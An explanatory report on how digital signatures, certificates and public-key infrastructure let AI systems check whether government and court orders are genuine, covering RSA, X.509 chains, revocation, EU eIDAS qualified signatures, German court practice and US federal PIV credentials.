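# Digital signatures and public-key infrastructure for authenticating government and court orders to AI

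## What is a digital signature, and what does a certificate add to it?

An AI system might receive a file that purports to be an order from a court or ministry to hand over a customer's records or shut down a service by midnight. Before weighing the order, the system has to decide whether the file is genuine. The letterhead, crest and case number don't help, since anyone with a word processor can copy them.

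Digital signatures are the main technical means of authenticating government and court orders to AI. A digital signature is a value that software computes from a document and a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. The two keys are linked numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret but can share the public key freely. A public-key infrastructure (PKI) is the system of keys, certificates, issuing bodies and rules that lets strangers check each other's signatures.

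Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman invented the concept of a digital signature in the 1970s but had no practical method for producing one. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published a method in 1978 in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. Their method, known as RSA after their initials, is still one of three that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology approves for federal agencies in its *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023).

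### How signing and checking work

Signing a file with RSA begins with computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. NIST expects a hash function to make it infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. If two such files were easy to find, a fraudster could prepare two orders with the same hash, get a clerk to sign the harmless one, and attach the signature to the other.

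The United Nations' 2009 guide *Promoting confidence in electronic commerce* describes how a digital signature is created and checked. The signer's software first defines exactly what will be signed. It computes a hash of that content, transforms the hash with the private key, and attaches the result to the document. The recipient's software computes a new hash from the document it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. The signature does not protect anything outside the signed content, such as extra instructions in a covering email.

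RSA does the transformation with remainders. In an example with very small numbers, the signer multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get n = 33, then picks two exponents, e = 3 and d = 7. The exponents work as a pair because 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. The public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is the pair (33, 7).

Suppose the hash of a court order is 4.

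- **Signing.** The signer raises 4 to the power 7, which gives 16,384, and keeps the remainder after division by 33. Since 16,384 = 496 × 33 + 16, the signature is 16.
- **Checking.** The verifier raises 16 to the power 3, which gives 4,096, and again keeps the remainder. Since 4,096 = 124 × 33 + 4, the result is 4. The verifier's own hash of the order is also 4, so the signature checks.
- **Checking an altered order.** Someone changes "30 days" to "90 days", and the hash of the file becomes 5. The signature still yields 4. The numbers differ and the check fails.

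To repair the forgery, the forger would need the signature for the hash 5, which is 14. The direct way to find it is to raise 5 to the power 7 modulo 33, which requires the private key. Raising a number to the power 7 and then to the power 3 is the same as raising it to the power 21, and for every number from 0 to 32, the result modulo 33 is the original number. Rivest and his co-authors proved that the same holds for any two distinct primes and any properly matched exponents.

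The toy key is insecure because anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11, work out the 20, and use it to find the secret 7. Real keys use a much larger n, which is difficult to factor. Rivest and colleagues recommended an n of 200 decimal digits; NIST now requires at least 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. The toy hash is also far too short. It has only 33 possible values, so about one altered order in 33 would happen to have the hash 4 and pass.

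A forger can also try to work backwards. Choose the signature 2 at random, cube it, and the result is 8, so 2 is a valid signature on any document whose hash is 8. With the toy hash such a document would turn up within minutes. With a real hash function the forger ends up holding a signature and a hash but no document to go with them. (Real RSA signatures also wrap the hash in a fixed format before the exponentiation, and the verifier checks the format too.)

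NIST warns that a failed signature check doesn't reveal whether the data is correct. It means only that the signature does not verify for that data with that key. Tampering would cause a failure, but so would using the wrong public key, or a records system changing the file's bits by converting it to a newer format. NIST tells verifiers to treat the signature as invalid and leaves the next step to each organisation's policy. An AI should therefore not rely on the signature, but the failed check alone does not show that anyone forged the order.

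### Typed names and pictures of signatures

Many official documents carry what people call a signature but use none of this cryptography. Rivest and colleagues wrote in 1978 that an electronic signature must depend on the message as well as the signer. Otherwise, a recipient could copy it from one document to another without being detected. The number 16 in the example is valid only for an order with the hash 4, so it would fail verification on an order with the hash 5. A picture of a judge's signature is the same whatever the order says, so it doesn't prevent this kind of copying.

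A typed name is the weakest evidence, because anyone can type it. A pasted image of a handwritten signature looks more official, but anyone with one genuine specimen, perhaps from a published judgment, can paste it onto any number of false orders. A scan of a paper order that a judge signed in ink is somewhat better evidence, because someone could compare it with the original. But the scan is only a picture, and a forger can change the text above the signature while leaving the signature intact. The United Nations guide concludes that neither typed names on unencrypted email nor scanned signatures can definitely prove who sent a message.

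These weak forms are nonetheless common, and often lawful. Reiniger and Francoeur (2010), in *Justice and Sheriff*, report that John Facciola, a federal magistrate judge in Washington, D.C., signed the first digitally signed judicial order in the United States on 26 August 2009. Most courts at that time asked only for a typed name or the mark "/s/". In law, "electronic signature" generally covers much more than cryptographic signatures. The model law from UNCITRAL (2001), the UN's trade-law commission, avoids favouring any one technology, and some legal systems sort electronic signatures into grades with different legal effects. An AI may therefore receive a genuine order that contains nothing it can check, so the absence of a digital signature is not evidence for or against an order's authenticity.

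### Why a public key identifies nobody

The pair (33, 3) does not identify a judge. According to the United Nations guide, a key pair "is simply a pair of numbers", with no built-in link to any person. NIST gives the example that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. An impostor can generate the keys, sign a false order, and send the public key along with it, and every calculation in the previous example will still give the correct result.

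The verifier can check mathematically that the signature fits the key, but it still needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to the court. Two parties who already know each other can confirm this by courier or telephone. An official could also publish a statement that a certain public key is hers, but according to the United Nations guide, strangers who rely on an unsupported statement run a great risk of trusting an impostor. Neither method would work well for an AI service that might receive orders from thousands of courts and agencies, most of them for the first time.

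The usual way to show who owns a public key is a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a named person, office or organisation. A certification authority issues and signs it. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard format for the internet. Each certificate contains a serial number, the issuer's name, start and end dates, the name of the subject (the key's owner), the subject's public key, and usually some extensions that limit what the key may be used for. The issuer's digital signature covers all of this and makes any change detectable, so a certificate can be sent over an untrusted network or stored on an untrusted server.

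A certificate's value depends on what the authority checked before signing it. The authority should verify the applicant's identity, because an applicant who deceives it will receive a certificate that is technically valid but misstates who they are. It should also make the applicant prove that they hold the private key. Otherwise, NIST explains, a dishonest applicant could get a certificate linking their own name to someone else's public key and then claim to have sent that person's messages.

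### A chain of three certificates

A certificate is itself signed, so the verifier needs a public key to check that signature and a reason to trust that key. These checks must end at a trust anchor, a public key that the verifier accepts without further proof and from which it derives all its other trust.

For example, a country might run a National Root authority that certifies a Courts Issuing Authority, which certifies individual judges, including a Judge Keller. An order from Judge Keller would then depend on three certificates.

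| Certificate | Subject | Issuer | Key that checks the certificate's signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust anchor | National Root | National Root | Its own |
| Issuing authority | Courts Issuing Authority | National Root | National Root's |
| Official | Judge Keller | Courts Issuing Authority | Courts Issuing Authority's |

The top row is circular because the National Root signed its own certificate. An impostor could make another self-signed certificate with the same name in a few seconds. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier trusts the anchor only because it arrived by some trustworthy route outside the system, and that the choice of anchor "is a matter of policy". Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had already described one such route, in which each new user would collect the central directory's public key in person, once, and keep it. The United Nations guide mentions a more modern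 possibility, in which a state prints a fingerprint of its root certificate in the official gazette.

A person therefore has to decide beforehand which anchors an AI system will accept, and for which countries and bodies. If the system accepts any root certificate that arrives with an order, the impostor from the previous section can still fool it by making two extra certificates. The anchor is also a single point of failure, because an attacker who obtains the National Root's private key can issue valid certificates for any false identity.

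From the anchor the verifier works downwards. At each certificate below it, the procedure in Cooper and colleagues requires four things:

- The signature on the certificate verifies with the public key from the level above.
- The current time falls between the certificate's start and end dates.
- The issuer has not revoked the certificate.
- The issuer's name in the certificate matches the subject's name from the level above.

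If all four checks pass for the Courts Issuing Authority's certificate, the verifier takes the public key from it and repeats the checks on Judge Keller's certificate. If those pass too, it uses Judge Keller's public key to check the signature on the order.

The verifier must also check that the Courts Issuing Authority's certificate marks it as a certification authority. Judge Keller's certificate must not do the same for her. Otherwise, she could use her own key to sign a certificate for "President of the Supreme Court", and the resulting chain of four certificates would pass all four checks. An issuer can also add an extension that limits which names an authority may certify, so that a body set up to certify judges cannot certify tax inspectors. If an extension is flagged "critical", a verifier that cannot process it must reject the certificate.

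### Expiry and revocation

Expiry is simple, because the end date is in the certificate. Revocation is an announcement that nobody should rely on a certificate any longer, even though it has not expired. It may be needed because a judge changes her name, leaves the bench, or has the device that holds her key stolen. The certificate cannot reflect any of this, since the issuer signed it beforehand and copies are already in circulation, so the verifier has to check separately whether it has been revoked.

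The older way to check whether a certificate has been revoked is to use a certificate revocation list. The authority regularly publishes a signed, dated list of the serial numbers of the certificates it has revoked, and the verifier checks that the number of Judge Keller's certificate is absent. Because the list is signed, the verifier can fetch it from a server it does not trust. But authorities issue these lists only hourly, daily or weekly, so if a theft is reported just after a weekly list comes out, verifiers may not find out for seven days.

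An online status check, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), shortens the wait. The verifier asks about one certificate, and according to Cooper and colleagues, the answer will reflect a revocation once the authority has accepted the report of it. But the verifier has to trust the service that answers, while it did not have to trust the server that stored the list.

Neither method can help until somebody reports the problem. If Judge Keller retires and no one tells the Courts Issuing Authority, her certificate remains valid until it expires. The list format has a field for the date on which the key is known or suspected to have been compromised, and that date can be earlier than the revocation. A signature that passed every check on Tuesday can therefore come under suspicion on Friday. A verifier with no network connection and no recent list has not finished the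 procedure, even if the signature is mathematically valid. An AI system in a closed environment could easily be in that position.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the data and that the data has not changed since.

The standards sometimes go further. NIST writes that once the verifier has the right assurances about identity and keys, a valid signature means "the key pair owner really signed the message". That holds only if the owner alone can use the key, which depends on arrangements outside the mathematics. Judge Facciola's arrangements, as Reiniger and Francoeur describe them, were thorough. He proved his identity in person to get the certificate, and his private key was kept in a secure device that he alone controlled and that required two separate proofs of identity before it would sign. Other signers are less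 careful. NIST notes that a third party that generates keys for an owner knows the private key and could pose as the owner. An assistant who has borrowed a judge's card and knows the PIN can also produce a signature that passes every check described here. Nor can checking the signature establish that the judge had the legal power to make the order, which is a question of law.

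## How do qualified signatures and seals work in the European Union?

Judge Keller's signature is only as reliable as the identity check behind her certificate and the protection of her private key. European Union law regulates both. The eIDAS Regulation (Regulation 910/2014, amended by Regulation 2024/1183) sorts electronic signatures into grades and gives each a legal effect. It also requires every Member State to publish a machine-readable list of the providers that may issue the highest grade of certificate.

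### The grades and their legal effects

Lawyers usually call the lowest grade of electronic signature a simple signature. Article 3 of the eIDAS Regulation, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *eIDAS-Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), defines an electronic signature as any electronic data, such as a typed name, that a person attaches to other data and uses to sign.

Article 26 sets four conditions for an advanced signature. It must be uniquely linked to the signer, it must be capable of identifying the signer, the signer must be able "with a high level of confidence" to keep sole control of the means of making it, and any later change to the signed data must be detectable. A digital signature with an ordinary certificate can meet all four.

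A qualified signature is an advanced signature made with a certified signing device and backed by a qualified certificate, which only a supervised provider may issue. Electronic seals, which are digital signatures in the name of an organisation rather than a person, have a parallel set of grades. The legal effects below come from the consolidated text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

| Kind | Legal effect | Article |
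|---|---|---|
| Any electronic signature | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified | 25(1) |
| Qualified signature | Equal to a handwritten signature | 25(2) |
| Any electronic seal | A court may not reject it solely because it is electronic or not qualified | 35(1) |
| Qualified seal | The law presumes that the data are intact and come from the stated origin | 35(2) |

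The word "solely" means a judge can still find that a typed name proves nothing. Article 2(3) also leaves national rules on form in place, so a country can require qualified signatures for its own judgments. Under Article 24a, every Member State must recognise a qualified signature or seal based on a certificate from any other Member State. This recognition covers only the grade of the signature, not whether a German order, for example, has any force in Spain.

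Article 36 requires an organisation to have its sealing key under its control but, unlike the rule for signatures, doesn't require sole control, so any number of employees or an automatic process may be able to apply the seal. A qualified seal from a ministry is therefore good evidence that the file came from the ministry, but it doesn't identify the official who approved it. The Regulation also doesn't treat a seal as equivalent to a handwritten signature, so a court's seal may not be enough where national law requires a judge's signature.

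### The certificate and the signing device

Article 24 requires a provider to verify an applicant's identity before issuing a qualified certificate. The provider can do so in person, through a high-assurance electronic identity, through an existing qualified signature or seal, or by another method that an accredited assessor has approved. If the provider decides to revoke a certificate, it must publish the revocation within 24 hours of receiving the request. It must also let anyone check a certificate's status automatically and free of charge, even after it has expired.

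The signing device may be a smart card, a USB token or a hardware module in a data centre. Bodies designated by the Member States certify these devices. Under Article 30, a certification lasts at most five years and depends on a vulnerability assessment every two years. The certifier must cancel it if a known weakness goes unfixed. Devices can have flaws, such as the one researchers found in 2017 in the chips of Estonia's identity cards.

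In remote signing, which Article 29a governs, the provider keeps the signer's private key in its own hardware and uses it when the signer asks. A judge who signs this way has "sole control" only in the sense of controlling a login. NIST's concern about third parties who hold other people's keys therefore applies. EU law permits the practice but restricts it to qualified providers, who may copy a key only for back-up and only as often as continuity of service requires.

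A qualified certificate need not mention the holder's job. By definition it confirms at least a person's name or a pseudonym, and under Article 28 any further attributes are optional. A certificate for "Anna Keller" can meet every requirement without showing that she is a judge. ETSI, the European standards body whose procedure most EU validators follow, notes in a 2021 draft of that procedure that a signer's position can matter more than the name. Its signature format has a field for the signer's role, but that field may contain either a signed statement from a third party or just the signer's own claim. An AI that reads "judge" there should check which of the two it is.

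### Finding out whom to trust

In the earlier example, Judge Keller's chain led up to a National Root that a person had to choose beforehand. In the EU scheme, the only certificate a person has to choose is the one that verifies the European Commission's list of trusted lists. The operator of an AI system has to obtain this certificate from the Commission by a reliable route and install it, and software can then find the other certificates.

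The software downloads the Commission's list and checks its signature. The list gives the address of each national list and the certificates needed to check its signature. Judge Keller's certificate is German, so the software fetches the German list, checks its signature, and looks for the provider that issued her certificate. If the provider appears there with the right status, the software can use the listed key as the trust anchor for her certificate.

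The *Trusted Lists Summary*, a status page on island.is, shows the Icelandic government's validator carrying out the first of these steps in August 2025. It had fetched the Commission's list number 370, issued the day before, and verified a signature in the Commission's name. The next update was due by 4 February 2026. A system that keeps using an old copy after the due date could miss that a provider has lost its status.

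According to Osborne Clarke's copy of Articles 21 and 22, a provider may start offering qualified services only after it submits an independent audit, the national supervisor verifies that it complies, and the national list shows its qualified status. Article 32 requires that a qualified provider issued the certificate, and that the certificate was qualified and valid at the time of signing. The list's current entry is not enough to establish this, so the software has to read the status history that the lists keep. If the provider lost its status on 1 April, a judgment that Judge Keller signed on 3 March can still carry a qualified signature.

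The trusted lists are limited because they list providers, not courts. In the earlier imaginary example, the Courts Issuing Authority certified only judges, so a chain through it indicated that the signer was a judge. A qualified provider may use the same issuing key to certify judges, accountants and the general public. An impostor whose real name is Anna Keller could buy a qualified certificate under that name and sign a false judgment with it, and every check against the lists would pass.

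A genuine signature can also be missing from the lists. Under Article 2(2), the Regulation does not apply to services used only within closed systems, and a court network may have its own certificates.

### Validating a signed judgment

Suppose that Judge Keller signs a judgment in PDF on 3 March 2026. Her qualified certificate runs from 1 June 2024 to 31 May 2026, and the file has no timestamp from a third party. An AI service receives it on 10 March. Its validator follows ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2024), the current edition of the standard EN 319 102-1. The Commission's rules for qualified validation services, on EUR-Lex, refer to the same edition. The building blocks of the procedure, in the standard's order, apply to the judgment like this:

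1. The validator checks the format. It finds the signature inside the PDF and confirms that it can read it.
2. It identifies the signing certificate. The signed data include a hash of Judge Keller's certificate, so nobody can substitute another certificate that has the same public key but a different name.
3. It loads its validation policy, which is the set of rules for this check. The policy determines which trust anchors and algorithms are acceptable and how old revocation data may be.
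4. It validates the certificate. It builds the chain to the provider on the German list, confirms that 10 March falls within the certificate's dates, and asks the provider whether the certificate has been revoked. The answer is ten minutes old and the policy allows a day, so it counts as fresh.
5. It checks the signature against the document with Judge Keller's public key.
6. It applies whatever constraints remain, for example that the signature must include a claimed signing time.

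Every check succeeds, and the validator returns "total-passed". The signature is technically valid, but its legal grade must be checked separately because ETSI expressly excludes legal validity from the standard. For the signature to count as qualified, Article 32 requires, among other things, that the certificate was qualified when she signed and that a qualified device created the signature.

A sample report from DSS, the Commission's open-source validator, shows both results. The report is in a file collection of the Apache Tika software project. The signature passed the technical process, but DSS graded it "AdESig-QC", an advanced signature with a qualified certificate. That is one step below a qualified signature, so Article 25(2) would not give it the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. A system would need to read the grade as well as the word "passed" to detect this.

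### Passed, failed and indeterminate

ETSI's 2021 draft defines three outcomes of signature validation. "Total-passed" means that the signature passed the cryptographic checks and every check in the policy. "Total-failed" means that the signature failed the format or cryptographic checks, or that there is proof the certificate was invalid when the signer used it. "Indeterminate" means that the available information is not enough to decide whether the signature passed or failed.

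The requirement of proof makes "indeterminate" results common. The draft lists six reasons for failure and eighteen named reasons for an indeterminate result. An expired or revoked certificate is not a failure in itself, because the judge may have signed before it expired or was revoked. Small changes to the example show how easily a genuine judgment can get an indeterminate result.

| Change to the example | Outcome | What the machine can do |
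|---|---|---|
| Someone alters "30 days" to "90 days" | Failed | Disregard the signature and ask for a fresh copy |
| The system has no recent revocation data | Indeterminate | Retry when new data should be available |
| No chain leads from the certificate to a trust anchor | Indeterminate | Fetch current lists and missing certificates, then retry |
| The check takes place in September 2026 | Indeterminate | Look for proof that the signature existed before 31 May |
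| The provider revoked the certificate on 6 March | Indeterminate | Look for proof that the signature existed before 6 March |
| The signature does not meet a condition in the policy | Indeterminate | Refer it to a person |

The revoked certificate is the hardest of these. The signature contains a signing time of 3 March, but that is only the signer's claim. A thief who took the card on 5 March could have set the computer's clock back. The signature can pass if it has a trustworthy timestamp from before the revocation. It definitely fails only if the validator has proof that it was made after the revocation, such as a timestamp from 8 March in the signed content. Without either, the validator cannot tell whether the judgment is genuine or forged.

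The September row will eventually apply to every signature that has no proof of time, unless the policy makes an exception. If an order validates successfully when it arrives, an AI service can avoid this problem by adding its own timestamp and keeping the revocation data.

ETSI leaves it to the application or its user to decide how to respond to an indeterminate result. A machine should treat the question as unanswered, read the detailed reason, fetch what is missing and try again. If revocation data is missing, the validator also has to report when it expects the data to become available, which matters if the order has a deadline. If the result stays indeterminate, a person should decide, because rejecting every such order would block many genuine ones and accepting them all would let forged orders through.

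A pass depends on the validation policy. If the policy has the validator ignore the revocation status of the certificates between the signer and the anchor, the validator will return "total-passed" where it would otherwise have returned "indeterminate". Two validators with different policies can therefore return different results for the same file. The full report is worth reading because it must list the checks that the policy switched off. Under Article 33, an AI service can also send the file to a qualified validation service, which returns an automated result under its own signature or seal.

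### How German courts and agencies sign

German law lets judges sign electronic judgments with qualified signatures. Where a statute requires a handwritten signature, the responsible person can instead add their name at the end of the electronic document and then a qualified signature. This rule is in section 130b of the code of civil procedure and, for the administrative courts, section 55a(7) of the code of administrative court procedure.

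In April 2025, a judge at Bavaria's highest administrative court told its president that he would keep signing on paper and leave the conversion to the registry. His panel was about to move to electronic files, and she refused. He argued that the law allowed his method and that judicial independence protected his choice of tools. In DienstG Nürnberg's *Dienstaufsicht* (2026), a service court that hears such disputes ruled against him on 13 March 2026 but allowed a further appeal. The court conceded that the statute did not expressly make paper an exception, and legal commentators disagree on this point. But it reasoned that the legislature had expected judges to sign electronically as a rule, and to use paper only where organisational or other reasons required it, such as for a decision made on call or a lay judge's signature.

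In the exceptional case that a judge signs on paper, a registry clerk has the judgment scanned, and the file gets a record confirming that the scan matches the original in appearance and content. The clerk puts a qualified signature on that record. The electronic judgment is genuine, but its only qualified signature is the clerk's. A system that requires the judge's name in the certificate would therefore reject it.

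Agencies may follow different signature rules. According to a German patent ruling in Omnilex (2013), the patent office's electronic decisions at that time carried the signers' names and an advanced signature rather than a qualified one. A verifier that required a qualified signature from every German authority would have wrongly rejected those decisions. A verifier should therefore apply the rules of the particular body that issued the document.

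### When a signature is missing or defective

Most of the German disputes about defective signatures concern papers that lawyers send to courts, and the courts can be strict. According to a Bundestag committee's summary of the rule, a lawyer can either file with a qualified signature or use a simpler signature and send the document through a secure channel. In one case reported in the newsletter of RAK Hamburg, the Hamburg bar association, an appeal with only a simple signature was sent from a colleague's secure mailbox. The filing was defective because it had no qualified signature and the signer was not the sender. The appeal court in Cologne rejected it. The Federal Court of Justice agreed that the appellant had missed the deadline but overturned the rejection, because a court that fails to point out such a defect must reinstate the appellant.

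RAK Hamburg's *BGH* (2023) reports another case, in which the qualified signature was on an attachment and the appeal itself had none. The Federal Court of Justice held that the signature on the attachment could not replace the missing one on the appeal. An AI that receives an order as a bundle of files faces the same problem, since a valid signature on an annex does not authenticate the order.

When a document relies on the secure-channel rule, part of the evidence that it is authentic is how it arrived, which the PDF alone does not record. An AI system that receives a forwarded copy may find no evidence of authenticity in it except a typed name. A simple signature must at least give the signer's name. RAK Hamburg also reports that the same court refused an appeal because it ended only with the word "Rechtsanwältin" (the feminine form of "lawyer").

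A court document can be unreliable even when its signature is in order. In October 2023, a Munich appeal court considered a hearing record that carried a qualified signature (Gesetze Bayern, 2023). The court did not fault the signature technically, but it denied the record evidential force because the time of signing contradicted the content. OLG München (2023) explains that whoever signs a record takes responsibility for its being correct and complete, which nobody can do before the event has happened. Validation software does not compare the signing time with the events described in the text. An AI that reads the document could, and it would have good reason to query a judgment signed before the hearing it reports.

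### Digital identity wallets

The 2024 amendment introduced the European Digital Identity Wallet, which might one day supply the signer's missing job title. The wallet is an app in which people can keep proofs of identity and other official documents, and Article 5a requires it to let them make qualified signatures. It can also hold electronic attestations of attributes, which are verifiable statements about a person's qualities, rights or permissions. Under Article 45f a public body responsible for an official register can issue these attestations, and under Article 45b every other Member State must recognise them as such. In principle a justice ministry could attest that Anna Keller is a serving judge, and a machine could check the attestation together with her signature. The machine would still have to check whether a judge of her court may make the order in question.

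The wallets are late. Each Member State was supposed to provide at least one by 24 December 2026, but only three of the 27 had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that Gatis Ozols, a senior official in the Latvian ministry responsible, expected practically no country to meet the deadline. The Commission was still working on the certification requirements, and Latvia was still preparing its regulations and procurement.

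## What does a United States federal credential say about the official who holds it?

A German judge's qualified certificate may give her name but not her job. The signing certificates of US federal officials usually omit the job too, although the government investigates the people who receive them. These certificates are normally stored on the chip of the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, the executive branch's identity badge.

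President George W. Bush ordered a common credential for federal employees and contractors in 2004, and NIST's *FIPS PUB 201-3* sets the current rules for it. The Department of Defense issues its own version, the Common Access Card, to service members, civilian staff and contractors. Bush addressed his order to executive departments and agencies, so it does not cover federal judges, who are in the judicial branch.

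### Who gets a card

Applicants must appear in person at least once, or use a supervised video station, and show two original identity documents, including at least one strong form of identification such as a passport. The agency photographs them and takes their fingerprints, which the FBI compares with its records. A background investigation is also required, but an agency may issue the card before the investigation ends if the FBI's criminal history check has come back clear. Before releasing the card, the issuer normally compares the applicant's fingerprints or face with the stored data so that nobody else can collect it.

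No employee can issue a card alone, which makes it harder for one corrupt official to create a false identity. A card lasts at most six years.

The name on the card is not always the holder's real name. If an agency decides that an employee needs protection from harassment or physical harm, it can approve a card under a pseudonym. At the Internal Revenue Service, a supervisor can approve the pseudonym. An AI that searched public records for the name could wrongly conclude that the official did not exist.

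### The keys on the card

A card for someone with a government email account holds at least four private keys.

| Key | Use | When the holder enters a PIN |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Logging in to federal systems | Once, to unlock the card |
| Card authentication | Proving that the card is genuine, for example at a door | Never |
| Digital signature | Signing documents and email | For every signature |
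| Key management | Decrypting email and files | Once, to unlock the card |

The card generates the signing key and cannot export it, so a thief needs the card itself to sign. The PIN has at least six digits, and the card locks after at most ten wrong attempts.

NIST requires "explicit user action" for each signature. An employee may unlock the card with a PIN in the morning and leave it in the reader all day. If that one PIN entry also unlocked the signing key, any malicious program on the computer could use the card to sign documents unnoticed. The protection is weaker if software remembers the PIN and supplies it again, because the card receives the same digits whether the employee or the software enters them. NIST covers this practice in separate guidance.

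### The federal root and the Federal Bridge

The Federal Common Policy Certification Authority is the trust anchor for the executive branch. According to the General Services Administration's *Federal Public Key Infrastructure 101*, most agencies get their certificates from approved contractors called shared service providers. A few, including the Departments of Defense and State, run their own certification authorities.

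The Federal Bridge connects the federal root to authorities that work under their own rules. Officials compare an outside authority's rules with the bridge's to see which assurance levels correspond. The bridge then signs a certificate for the authority's key, a step called cross-certification. Independent auditors check the authority every year. Common Access Cards connect to the federal root through the bridge, as do certificates from private issuers such as IdenTrust, whose customers do business with the government but don't work for it. A chain that ends at the federal root therefore doesn't prove that the signer is a federal official.

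A verifier can learn more from the policy identifier, a string of numbers in the certificate that shows which rules the issuer followed. The rules are in the Federal PKI Policy Authority's *X.509 Certificate Policy for the U.S. Federal PKI Common Policy Framework* (2025), or Common Policy. The signing certificate on a PIV card normally contains 2.16.840.1.101.3.2.1.3.7, which means the issuer checked the holder's identity and the private key is in secure hardware. If the last number is 6, the key may be in ordinary software. An agency that runs its own certificate authority may still use its own identifiers if the bridge has matched them to the federal ones.

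### A signing certificate, field by field

Suppose that Laura B. Chen works for the National Park Service. Under the Common Policy, her signing certificate would look roughly like this.

| Field | Content | What a verifier can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The name of a certification authority | Whose key checks the certificate |
| Validity | 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2028 | When the certificate expires, which is no later than the card does |
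| Organisation | U.S. Government, Department of the Interior, National Park Service | Her employer |
| Common name | Laura B. Chen | Her name |
| Public key | A very large number | The key that checks her signatures |
| Alternative name | Her work email address | Which email account the issuer linked to her |
| Certificate policy | 2.16.840.1.101.3.2.1.3.7 | The assurance level |
| Key usage | Digital signature | What she may use the key for |
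| Status addresses | Web addresses | Where to check for revocation |

If Chen were a contractor, the word "(affiliate)" would follow her name. An issuer may also add a number to distinguish her from another Laura B. Chen.

This certificate would not distinguish a park ranger from the director of the National Park Service. The Common Policy allows several formats for a person's name, none of which includes a job title. It also forbids issuers to use the optional extra organisational unit to separate one part of an agency from another. The certificate does not list the holder's powers or any limits on them, such as a region or a sum of money.

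The certificate also doesn't show whether an official is serving in an acting role. If Chen becomes acting director, her certificate need not change, either then or when the appointment lapses. The plastic card may have a rank printed on it, but the recipient of a signed PDF doesn't see the card. The Common Policy permits separate certificates that name an office, but agencies normally issue these in addition to the personal one.

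### When an official leaves

An agency must terminate the card of an employee who leaves federal service. If it cannot collect and destroy the card, it must tell the certification authority to revoke the certificates. NIST allows 18 hours for this and recommends emergency procedures where 18 hours is too long. The 18 hours start when someone gives notice, which may be well after the official has left.

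Suppose Chen resigns at 5 p.m. on a Friday and keeps her card, and her agency gives notice at 9 a.m. on Monday. The deadline for revocation is 3 a.m. on Tuesday, 82 hours after she left. Until the revocation takes effect, she can sign an order in her old agency's name that will pass every check.

Some verifiers will learn of the revocation even later. The Federal PKI Policy Authority requires issuers with online systems to publish a new revocation list at least every 18 hours. But a list from a shared service provider may set its next update up to 48 hours away, and for other issuers the limit is 180 hours, or seven and a half days. A system that stored the last list before the revocation could treat it as current until the next-update time. Issuers must also run an online status service, but they need to update it only as often as the lists, so its answers can be several hours old. An AI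 that receives a drastic order could wait a day and check again before acting, if the deadline allows.

An unrevoked certificate is not evidence that its holder still works for the government. If Chen hands in her card when she leaves, revoking her certificate is recommended but optional, provided that the agency keeps the card safe, promptly destroys it or erases its keys, and has no reason to think that anyone has compromised the key. Her certificate could pass revocation checks until April 2028 if the agency doesn't revoke it. Nobody can make new signatures with a destroyed key, but an order that Chen signed before leaving could arrive months later and still pass.

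The loss of a post is harder to detect when the official stays at the same agency. The certificate names only the person and the agency, so it remains accurate and the issuer has no reason to revoke it when the official changes jobs.

### Which documents officials sign this way

Agencies use these signatures when they send rules and notices to the Office of the Federal Register, which publishes the government's daily journal. In *Using this Web Portal*, the Office tells registered agency users to submit Word files signed with a certificate that the Federal Bridge recognises. The Office says most PIV cards qualify. In 2015, an average of 49% of the documents it published had arrived digitally, according to its *2nd Annual PKI Conference* (2015). GSA now describes a digital signature as a requirement for submissions, although *Form of document*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, still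 provides for paper.

The Office's rules supply some of the information that the certificate omits. GSA's *Digitally Sign an Office of the Federal Register Document* (2018) explains that the signer must be the person named in the signature block, and that the title given there must relate to the signer's authority to sign. The signature covers the title, but the title is still only the signer's own statement.

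GSA's *Delegated Digital Signature Playbook* (2026) describes an exception for unavailable senior officials, in which a delegate holds the key for a certificate that names the official. The certificate has the same policy identifier as an ordinary PIV signing certificate, so software has to read the name fields to tell them apart.

The signed Word file goes to the Office, while the public reads the published edition, which is a different file. An AI therefore could not use a published rule to check the official's own signature.

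Some internal forms also need digital signatures. If an agency accepts electronic signatures on the SF 312, a secrecy agreement for people with access to classified information, the Federal Register's *Classified National Security Information* (2022) requires them to be digital signatures. The rule argues that a digital signature also proves consent, meaning the person intended to sign. The signer's PIN supports that argument only if nobody else knows it.

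Many other official documents have no such signature. FIPS 201-3 puts a signing key on the card but doesn't require officials to use it when they issue a subpoena or demand records from a company. The Common Policy covers only unclassified information, so it doesn't apply to classified orders.

### Why ordinary programs reject genuine signatures

Operating systems and browsers come with lists of root certificates that they trust by default. Of the main programs that manage such lists, GSA names only Adobe's as including the federal root. Microsoft's, Apple's, Mozilla's and Java's leave it out. Many servers run on Linux systems, which use Mozilla's list. An AI service with default settings would probably find no trust anchor for Chen's signature and get an indeterminate result, even if the signature were genuine.

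The omission is partly the government's own choice. The Federal PKI Policy Authority asked Microsoft to remove the root, according to GSA's *Federal Common Policy CA Removal from Microsoft Trust Store Impact*. Apple's systems stopped trusting it by default in September 2018, and GSA warned that users would see errors when they encountered federal certificates.

As with the European Commission's certificate, the operator of an AI system has to obtain the federal root by a reliable route and install it. The system should also check the policy identifier and the organisation field, since outsiders' certificates can reach the same root through the bridge. Adobe's software applies a similar filter, accepting federal certificates only under certain identifiers, which do not include the one that allows software keys.

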